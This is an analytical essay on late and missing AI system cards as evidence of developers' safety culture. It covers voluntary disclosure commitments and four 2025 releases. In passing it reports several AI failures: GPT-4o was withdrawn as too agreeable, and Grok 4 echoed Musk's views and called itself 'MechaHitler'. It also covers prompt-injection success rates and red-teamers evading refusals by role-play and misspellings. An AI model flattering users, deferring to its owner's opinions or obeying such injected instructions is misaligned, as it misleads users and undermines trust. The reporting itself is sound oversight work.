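# Late and missing system cards as evidence about safety culture at AI developers

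## What system cards are and when developers promised to publish them

A system card is a public document in which the developer of an AI model describes how it tested the model, what the model can and cannot do, which risks it found and what safeguards it added. Some developers, including Google, call it a model card. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually publish one when they release a major model, but some cards have appeared weeks late or not at all. Critics take late and missing cards as evidence that a developer puts speed ahead of safety. Google has answered that it finished its tests before release and that the document was on its way.

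The documentation lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its system card. Anyone can calculate it because both dates are public. A lag of zero or less means the card was on time. How much a long lag counts against a developer depends partly on what the developer had promised, and the promises are less specific about timing than critics suggest.

### From model card to system card

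*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card, a record of a page or two to go with a trained model. The card would list the model's intended uses, the data its makers trained and tested it on, how well it performed for different groups of people, and ethical considerations. The paper's examples covered two small models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. The format became popular after Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, adopted it.

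*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares 26 AI ethics guidelines with ten published model cards, among other material. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The cards consistently covered data, training and test results, but rarely the measures for security, harm prevention and privacy that the guidelines stress. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that the 2019 template is partly to blame, because it left ethics as a vague item at the bottom of the form. All ten cards describe models that anyone can download, so the finding does not apply directly to the much longer cards of the largest developers.

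OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, together with the model. The card reported what more than 50 outside experts had managed to get out of the model, including advice on weapons and material for disinformation, and showed answers from an early version beside answers from the launched version. It also described a test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. Error rates would have shown little about GPT-4's dangers because the model had no single intended use. The document is called a "system" card because it covers the model together with the filters, usage rules and monitoring that the developer puts around it.

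Later cards have kept to that plan. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, they generally contain detailed information on safety testing procedures and results. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its models could help someone through five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and refers readers to its past system cards for details. The cards are still the developer's own account. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and noted that "the most decision-critical evidence remains inside the organisation".

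The name also covers documents of very different depth. *Model cards*, the web page where Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, lists its cards, defines them as "simple, structured overviews", which is close to the 2019 idea. Google DeepMind puts its full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the card. One developer's card may therefore correspond to two documents at another, and anyone measuring lag has to decide which document's publication date to use. Google's list also has a single column for the "published or updated date", so it no longer shows when a revised card first appeared.

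### The wording of the promises

In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments on AI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Others joined later. In the full text, contained in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

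The commitment has no deadline. The closest it comes is in the preamble, where companies accept a duty to make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public", a duty explained as including making the results of safety assessments public. A critic can read this as a promise to publish before launch, but the operative clause does not repeat it, and a developer could fairly reply that "before" applies to the testing and not the publishing. The stated purpose supports the critic's reading somewhat better. The companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report published six weeks after launch comes too late to inform people who used the model in those weeks.

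The commitment is also narrow in scope. It applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and their peers. Under this wording, a developer owes no report for releasing the second-best model in the world or a small, cheap version of an older model. A company's own marketing often determines whether a model is in scope. Transformer argued in March 2025 that Google had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro within scope by advertising it as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks.

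On October 30, 2023, the G7 governments agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which calls for "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" of advanced AI systems. This is broader than the White House scope, because a release can be significant without beating every rival. The code is also softer, because the governments describe it as voluntary guidance, say what organisations "should" do, and again set no date. Organisations "may endorse" the code, but it has no list of signatories. Nolan and Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, counts Google among the companies that committed to comply.

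A reporting scheme for the code followed in February 2025. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first to file. These reports cover an organisation's general practices, so a company can file one and still release a model without a card.

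The third text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI are American. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. This is the relevant pledge for xAI, which was not among the seven companies of July 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories added on February 7, 2025, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

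At Seoul the companies affirmed a list of best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This phrase copies the heading of the White House commitment word for word, and the G7 code has nearly the same one. The Seoul text omits the next sentence of the White House commitment, which calls for a report for every significant release. Its definition of frontier AI is wider, since it includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced and so covers the second-best model too. But the companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive to a degree disproportionate to its benefit to society. The only deadline in the text is for safety frameworks, which are policies on handling severe risks. Each signatory was to publish one by the next summit, in France.

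Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names the twelve. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories are not on that list, so not all of them published a framework, even though they had promised one by a set date.

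OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) commits the company to releasing information about its results "for major deployments", but does not define "major" or give a date. The internal timing is much stricter. Every covered model must go through a set of automated evaluations before deployment, and the results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. Under this process, most of the information needed for a system card should exist before launch, and only its publication lacks a deadline. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law.

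Anthropic comes closest to a deadline. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk analysis "when we publicly deploy" a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. The policy allows 30 days for certain models that Anthropic uses only internally. It also provides for Risk Reports every three to six months, which Anthropic distinguishes from system cards because they do not accompany each release. The first of those reports describes Anthropic's system cards as "published each time we release a model", but this is a description of its practice, and the binding commitment covers fewer models, which Anthropic chooses.

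In its public description of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says that results appear in its safety reports and cards, but does not say when.

| Promise | Models covered | Deadline for a report on a model | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Generative models more powerful than any yet released | None | Seven companies at first |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Advanced AI systems, at each significant release | None | No list; organisations may endorse it |
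| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | None; the only date is for safety frameworks | 16 companies, later 20 |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | "Major deployments" | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | Models it judges significantly more capable | On public deployment | Anthropic |

Most of these promises set no deadline, so by custom a card counts as "late" if it appears after the model's release. Transformer, for example, criticised Google by pointing out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had released cards with their models. A developer that never publishes anything on a model within scope has broken the White House promise, but without a deadline nobody can say on which day the breach occurs. Google told Fortune in April 2025 that its report was "forthcoming", and the 2023 wording put no limit on how long it could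 keep giving that answer. Fortune's headline described an "apparent violation", which is about as strong a claim as the text supports. Firm deadlines came with legislation, most importantly California's SB 53, which requires a report by the time a covered model is deployed.

### Safety culture and behavioral indicators

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats safety when it competes with other aims. The phrase entered wide use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when nuclear experts wanted a name for failings in the organisation as well as in the reactor. Any company will favour safety when it doesn't conflict with other aims, so evidence of safety culture has to come from occasions when it does. A model launch is such an occasion if the model is ready before its system card, because the developer has to decide whether to delay the launch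 or publish the card late.

Outsiders cannot see a developer's habits and priorities, and they rarely get to interview its staff. They rely instead on behavioral indicators, which are acts they can observe and count, to provide evidence about those habits and priorities. One such indicator is whether a developer publishes its system card by release day.

Assessors like to measure routine acts because the catastrophes they care about are too rare to test a measure against. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 3 percent chance. The chance that neither has a catastrophe in ten years is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰, or about 67 percent, and in that case their accident records would be the same. Releases are far more frequent. Google DeepMind published or updated four Gemini cards between August 26 and September 24, 2026, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it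 could deploy better models "more often than ever". At ten releases a year, a decade would provide a hundred observations for each developer.

Even with many observations, a count of late system cards is informative about safety culture only if developers with a weak safety culture are late more often than developers with a strong one, and for reasons related to safety.

### Two readings of a late card

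Critics treat the delays as evidence about safety culture. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that fail to meet their most basic transparency commitments are "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". In the same article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison assumes that a late document means late safety work. Transformer made the more careful claim that without a card, the public does not know whether the developer tested the model at all.

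The rival explanation is that system cards lag because of release pace and product decisions. On this view, the tests happen on time, but the write-up falls behind because launches come quickly or because the company does not regard the launch as the real one. Developers often open a model to outside users under a label such as "preview" or "experimental" and declare it a finished product only later, at general availability. A team that prepares its card for general availability will look late to anyone who counts from the preview. Two pieces of evidence fit this explanation, though both come from the companies themselves. Google told Fortune that testing had taken place before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a research tool, without a card in early 2025, but supplied some information about its safety tests when Transformer asked.

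If lag reflects safety culture, developers with late cards should also look worse on other evidence about how they treat safety, and they should be late in quiet months as well as busy ones. If it reflects pace and product decisions, lag should grow when releases are close together and be concentrated in previews. But companies choose their own pace, and Bankston sees the haste as the failing and the missing card as a sign of it. So a finding that lag rises with the number of releases would not clear a developer unless rivals that release just as often are also late.

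## Four releases of 2025 with late or missing cards

The dispute over late cards grew out of four releases between February and July 2025: deep research and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. No law yet set a deadline for system cards, so each company decided when to publish one and how to justify the decision.

### OpenAI's deep research

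Deep research is a tool inside ChatGPT that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on February 2, 2025, for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a model the public could not yet use in any other form.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), was mostly about what the tool could do. The model behind it answered 26.6 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 9.1 percent for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a short section on limitations, OpenAI warned that the tool might invent facts or sound more confident than it should. OpenAI gave no safety results and said only that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks and months and that, if its safety checks went well, subscribers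 to the $20 Plus plan would get access in about a month.

A day later OpenAI added a paragraph to the announcement, saying it had tested the early o3 model for safety and rated it "Medium" on the four-step risk scale of its Preparedness Framework. It said it would share its findings "in a system card when we widen access to Plus users". A copy of the announcement saved on February 21 already contains the paragraph, which confirms that OpenAI made this promise before it released the card rather than editing it in afterwards.

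OpenAI kept the promise on schedule. It extended the tool to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on February 5, without a card, and to all Plus subscribers on February 25. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, linked to it that day in a post about the Plus rollout. The documentation lag is 23 days counted from the first release to Pro subscribers and zero counted from the release to Plus subscribers.

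In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had conducted safety tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It also wrote that it had found ways to improve its methods through those tests, and that it "took the time before broadening the release" to do more human and automated testing for some risks. OpenAI was therefore still testing the tool for those risks while paying customers were using it, so the late card seems to reflect unfinished testing as well as late paperwork.

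Some of the card's contents would have mattered to people in the first three weeks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had rated the model medium in all four of the risk categories it then used. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity, and medium was the highest rating at which the company allowed deployment. The paragraph of February 3 had given the overall rating but not the cybersecurity rating.

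The card also covered prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model obeys them. In the worst case OpenAI measured, the attacks worked in 5 of 27 attempts before it added protections and in 1 of 38 afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attackers might use more advanced methods than its tests did. A Pro subscriber deciding in early February whether to give the tool confidential files could have used that information.

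Critics objected to the launch before OpenAI published the card. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argued in *AI Safety Newsletter 47* that the launch "appears to violate" OpenAI's White House commitment, because it gave the public its first access to the full o3 model. In a post on his AI blog, *We're in Deep Research*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. He noted that OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller model, two days earlier, which suggests that the company could produce one on time when it chose to.

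Mowshowitz also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who regretted that the announcement did not even briefly discuss red teaming (adversarial testing). Brundage could not tell from OpenAI's wording whether the company had run its automated tests but not yet begun the human ones. According to the card, outside red-teamers had tested the model, and some had got round its refusals with role-play or deliberate misspellings. This resolves Brundage's uncertainty only in part, because OpenAI does not say when they did the work.

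OpenAI told Mowshowitz, who had asked the company about its policy, that a release to Pro subscribers alone does not require a system card. It said it runs safety tests before even a limited release, but feels obliged to share the results only once a model reaches Plus subscribers, free users or developers who pay to build on it. Mowshowitz disagreed with that threshold because anyone could pay $200 for access and open a second account to get more queries. He argued that such a release is not very limited when it comes to the worst kinds of misuse.

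Mowshowitz had some sympathy for OpenAI's hurry. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a rival reasoning model that attracted enormous attention, and he suspected that OpenAI had rushed to release deep research in response, though he stressed that nobody had confirmed this. But the precedent worried him. If OpenAI behaved this way under moderate pressure, he expected it to behave worse when the stakes and pressure were higher.

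To OpenAI's credit, it stated its position the day after launch and stuck to it. It could also point out that the White House text covers "public releases" and argue that a $200 tier is not fully public. That argument is rather weak, because anyone with a credit card can buy access and nothing in the 2023 or 2024 commitments exempts expensive releases.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a card. It called the model "experimental" at first and "preview" by mid-April, but advertised it as Google's most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

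On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson named two kinds of pre-release test, "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations", but gave no results for either. Google had still not published a card a week later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article.

Google had also not answered Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model. It had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini, and at Seoul it had promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in its risk assessments. Nolan and Kahn suggested that failing to answer might breach that promise.

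Google published the card 22 days after the release, on April 16. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) repeated that the company had tested the model before release, and this time explained the terms. Development evaluations take place during and after training. People outside the team that builds the model run assurance evaluations, and they withhold their test prompts from that team so that it cannot train the model to pass. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results and decides on release.

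If this account is accurate, Google had safety results on March 25 and could have published at least a summary. The benchmark scores in the card are consistent with the account, since Google dates them to March 2025 and ran them on the experimental version. But those scores measure capability, so Google's own statement is the only evidence of when it ran the safety tests.

Google published a card after 22 days, but critics found it thin. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among those it had run, but gave no results for them, so the public still lacked the results that bear most directly on catastrophic misuse. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon".

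Google also came closest in the card to arguing that a preview can have shorter documentation than a finished product. It wrote that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would come after it had made the 2.5 series generally available. That is a reasonable explanation for the timing of the technical report.

It explains the card's timing much less well. Google published the card while the model was still a preview, so it evidently thought a preview needed one. If a preview needs a card, users needed this one on March 25, when they got the model. A plausible defence is that an experimental version may change within weeks and the company doesn't want to document it twice, but Google doesn't make that argument in the card.

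Google published an updated card and the technical report in June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, writes that the longer report came out in late June, "months after the full version was released". This conflicts with the same article's account that Google was still promising in May to publish the report once it had made a final version fully available. General availability therefore came no earlier than May, at most two months before the report. The gap is several months only if counted from the preview in March. The difference matters because "months after the full version" would mean that Google had broken its own rule, and the dates do not support that.

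In August, the activist group PauseAI published the complaint with the most signatures, an open letter from 60 British lawmakers. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card contained nothing substantial about outside tests and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

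According to Nolan, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name each release's outside testers and the dates of their tests. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too.

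The lawmakers' case was weaker on the delay than on outside testing. Their first two requests would have supplied the definition and timetable that the Seoul text lacks, so they were in effect asking Google to adopt the rule they accused it of breaking. On outside testing, Google had made a fairly specific promise and had not answered a direct question in April. In August, five months after the release, the spokesperson named the British institute but did not say when it had run its tests or what it had found.

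### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, two days before Google's card appeared. It offered the model and two smaller versions, mini and nano, only through its API, the paid interface programmers use to build a model into their own software.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, is written for those programmers. Most of it consists of benchmark results and the experiences of firms that tried the model early, such as Thomson Reuters and Carlyle. GPT-4.1 completed 54.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 33.2 percent for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a leading model for coding".

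OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and announced that it would not publish one. Nolan reports that the company argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because reasoning models such as o3 did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI had accepted an obligation to publish a card for deep research and disputed only the timing, but it denied having that obligation for GPT-4.1.

OpenAI had a good case under the letter of the White House commitment, which leaves out models behind the frontier. The scores in its launch post show GPT-4.1 well behind older models in some fields. It got 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where o1 had got 74.3. OpenAI's case is weaker under the G7 code, which is voluntary but has a wider test of "significant" releases. The company announced major gains in coding and planned to retire another model in favour of GPT-4.1, so it could hardly call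 the release insignificant.

The exemption also fits poorly with what OpenAI told Mowshowitz in February. It said then that disclosure depended on who had access to a model, and it listed API availability as one of the kinds of access that require it. GPT-4.1 was available through the API from its first day. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI believes that it owes a card only for a frontier model, and only once enough people can use it. In that case, though, OpenAI mentioned only the access condition in February and only the frontier condition in April, and each time the condition it mentioned was one that excused it from publishing a card on launch day.

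In May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Paying subscribers could select it, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini as the default model, including on the free plan. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had planned to keep the model in the API and that Michelle Pokrass, an OpenAI research lead, attributed the change to user demand. Anyone with a ChatGPT account might now use what had been a tool for programmers, but OpenAI's grounds for exempting it from a system card did not change and concerned only its capability.

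OpenAI still published no card, but it launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website listing test scores for its models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe answers in standard refusal tests, and 0.86 on harder prompts. It scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks on which GPT-4o mini and o3 did better.

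VentureBeat took the higher score as a sign of robust safety in ordinary use, but that is hard to judge without an account of how OpenAI ran each test. In the deep research card, OpenAI explained that it can score StrongReject over all the jailbreaks in the set or over only the most effective tenth, and it stated which method it had used. A reader who has only the figure of 0.23 can't tell which method produced it.

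The hub gave the public real information about GPT-4.1 a month after launch, so the model was not wholly undocumented. But none of the scores VentureBeat reported covers whether the model can help users with weapons or hacking, which OpenAI's cards for its strongest models cover.

Jurinčić, whose team at the security firm SplxAI had examined GPT-4.1, told the computer security news site CyberScoop that he saw less of a difference than OpenAI does between frontier models and fine-tuned ones (existing models that a developer has adapted with further training). OpenAI kept comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so he expected many of them to switch to GPT-4.1.

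His objection is about how widely people would use the model, which OpenAI's defence does not address. A model that trails the frontier is unlikely to give anyone a dangerous ability that stronger models don't. But it can still fail in ordinary ways, and if it becomes the default for a very large number of users, those failures will affect more people than those of a stronger model behind a $200 subscription.

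### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4, the new version of its chatbot, on July 9, 2025. It published no card and no safety results, and it had published none for earlier versions of Grok either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The promise that applied was the one xAI had made at Seoul.

xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. It did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would be published. Google had at least told Fortune in April that a card was coming.

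xAI did disclose some faults after the launch. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the internet and picked up a viral joke in which an earlier version had called itself "MechaHitler". Asked for its opinion on a topic, it had looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said and aligned itself with that. The company wrote that it had changed the model's instructions to prevent both and had posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This was useful, and more open than a silent fix would have been. But it told the public about faults that had come to light in use, and nothing about what xAI had looked for beforehand.

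The sharpest criticism came from safety researchers at competing companies. Al-Sibai collected their posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had published no system card and no information on tests for dangerous capabilities, and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. He pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek usually publish such documents.

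Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said that both at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented their findings, whereas "xAI does not." He also wondered whether xAI had run its tests properly and whether the results would have called for more safeguards, questions that an outsider would look to a system card to answer.

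Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Nolan notes that Hendrycks did not give the results.

All three had a stake in the dispute. Barak and Marks worked for rivals. Barak acknowledged this but said "it's not about competition", and his employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. Hendrycks advised the company he was defending. In February, the Center for AI Safety had criticised OpenAI for launching deep research without a card, which was much the same complaint as the one about Grok 4.

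Hendrycks's reply contradicts Marks's claim that xAI does nothing to assess safety. It doesn't answer the complaint about documentation, and in one respect makes it more serious, because a company that has run tests and launches without a card has chosen to withhold results it could have reported, at least for a time. If Hendrycks was right, Grok 4 is poor evidence that xAI neglected testing, but better evidence that it gave little weight to informing the public.

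xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, somewhere between 23 and 53 days after the launch. Its appearance showed that the company could document the model, and that Nolan's description of xAI in July, as having apparently skipped the report entirely, had been correct only for the time being. It could not do much to settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks, which was about what xAI had done before July 9. Outsiders can check the date on a card but not the dates of the tests behind it.

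### Four kinds of event

| Release | First outside access | Card | Days between them | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2, Pro subscribers | February 25 | 23 | A card is due once Plus subscribers have access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, as "experimental" | April 16 | 22 | Tests complete, card "forthcoming" |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, API | None | No lag to count | "Not a frontier model" |
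| Grok 4 | July 9 | August | 23 to 53 | None |

The deep research card was late in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI had announced deep research as a product and charged for it, without calling it a preview or an experiment. This distinguishes the case from Google's, though OpenAI could object that the Pro launch was only partial.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out 22 days after the model's preview launch on March 25 but at least two weeks before general availability, so whether it was late depends on which date counts as the release. Anyone comparing developers has to use the same starting point for all of them, or a company could improve its record just by calling its launches previews.

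OpenAI declared GPT-4.1 exempt from needing a system card, so there is no lag between release and card to measure. Anyone who accepts the exemption will leave the model out of the count, while anyone who rejects it has a censored case, meaning that the card had not appeared by the day of counting and the lag is known only to exceed the number of days since release.

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and supplied one later. An observer would have recorded the card as missing in July but as late in September. The delay may have been no longer than OpenAI's for deep research, so the two releases could look alike by dates alone. However, OpenAI had told its customers within a day when to expect a card, while xAI had not told its customers whether there would be one.

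## Counting late and missing cards release by release

The documentation lag is L = c − r, where r is the release date and c is the date of the card. The on-time rate is the share of a developer's counted releases with L ≤ 0. Anyone calculating the rate has to decide which event counts as the release, which document counts as the card, and which releases to include. For OpenAI and Google, those decisions can change the on-time rate from mediocre to perfect.

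### When the clock starts

Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came out 22 days after the preview launch but at least 15 days before general availability, so whether it counts as late depends on which date is treated as the release.

The argument for waiting until general availability before counting a card as due is that the developer may still change the model. But people use previews just as they use finished products, and under that rule the launch of Gemini 3 would not count as a release. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced Google's next flagship "in preview" and called it the best in the world at multimodal understanding. Google put it into a range of its products the same day.

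Some previews never become finished products. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that the company released it "as an experimental model only". If lateness is measured from general availability, Gemini 2.0 Pro never had a release date, so its card can't be counted as late, however many people used the model.

Anyone who checks only chat apps, or only APIs, will also get some release dates wrong, because developers don't always release a model through both at once. OpenAI sold GPT-4.1 through its API for a month before adding it to ChatGPT. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the model as available in the company's consumer apps, whereas xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 lists the API and the coding tool Cursor, with the consumer apps to follow "at a later date".

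GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measures a related delay, how long European users waited for models already available in the United States, and shows that the result can depend heavily on the release channel. Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the US as a web app but on the same day as an API.

The fairest date to count from is the first day any member of the public could use the model, free or paid, whatever the developer called the release. This leaves out trusted-access programs, in which a developer gives a model only to selected organisations, as GovAI notes Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Leaving them out is debatable, since selected users can also cause harm, but the promises of 2023 were about public releases.

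### Which document stops the clock

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, someone measuring the lag could count to the April card or to the June technical report. Google DeepMind's index dates the card June 27, 2025, but that is the date of an update. Anyone who took c from the index would report a lag of 94 days.

Developers also document several models in one place. Anthropic wrote a joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, its *Model Release Notes* referred users to the o3 card for "full safety details" because o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3. Sharing a card is reasonable if the two models behave alike, but o3-pro thinks for longer and OpenAI advertised it as more reliable. A workable rule is to accept a shared card or an addendum if the developer has named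 it as the model's documentation by release day.

The rule would not help OpenAI with GPT-4.1. In its release notes of May 14, 2025, the company directed users to the Safety Evaluations Hub for detailed results. The lag would be 30 days if the hub counted as a card, but OpenAI distinguishes the two. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying that system cards describe safety "at launch", while the hub lets it share results on an ongoing basis.

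Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists changes made on February 6, 10 and 17. One corrected a test score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. Another changed a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to cover "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said was the original wording. The list also links to a separate Sabotage Risk Report of February 10. That report's lag should be measured separately, because the card was already public without it.

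A log like this helps someone counting late cards even when a card has no exact date. Anthropic dated the Opus 4.6 card only "February 2026", but it corrected the card on February 6, so it must have published it on or before that day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card was published on April 23, 2026 and updated on April 24, and the reference list of *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives both dates.

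Google makes late cards harder to count. It dated the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) only by month and warned that it may update cards "from time-to-time". ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to companies' documents, lists a revision to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card on August 7, 2026, but Google's index still gives February 19. The revision changed only a list of newer cards and removed no safety information, but it shows that the index misses some changes. Anyone who wants a card's original text therefore needs an archived copy.

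The measured delay should end with the card's first public version, since that is when users get something to read. But a developer could publish a two-page stub on release day, add the test results a month later, and still be counted as on time. A careful counter would therefore also record the date of the first version that contains results on dangerous capabilities.

### Which releases belong in the count

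GovAI counted 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Free Systems, a project that turned model cards into trading cards, chose 28 models from nine developers. Both counts are valid, but they would give different on-time rates because GovAI's includes many minor versions.

A model family can be counted as one release or several. Google (2026), a summary of training data published to comply with EU law, describes a "Gemini 3 Pro family" that includes Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others. Google's index has eight separate cards for the models in that family. If one of the eight had been late, the on-time rate would be seven in eight counted by card, but counted by family, the single release would be either on time or late, depending on which model's card was late.

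Exemptions, such as the one OpenAI claimed for GPT-4.1, are harder to classify because the developer decides whether its own release is exempt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by TechCrunch (2025), pointed out that the norms are voluntary and that each company decides "whether or when to release a system card". He is right that companies aren't obliged to publish one, but the count measures what they do, so an exempted release without a card still counts as missing one.

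Anyone who accepts OpenAI's exemption also has to apply it to other developers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model to be no more capable overall than its earlier Claude Fable 5. It wrote much the same in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. A strict frontier rule would therefore remove three published cards from Anthropic's count, as well as one missing card from OpenAI's.

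A count based on model names misses updates released under an existing name, even those that change behaviour enough for the developer to reverse them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. In June it withdrew an o4-mini update released less than a week earlier, after automated monitoring found more content that needed flagging. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) says that major updates and safety interventions "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to documentation.

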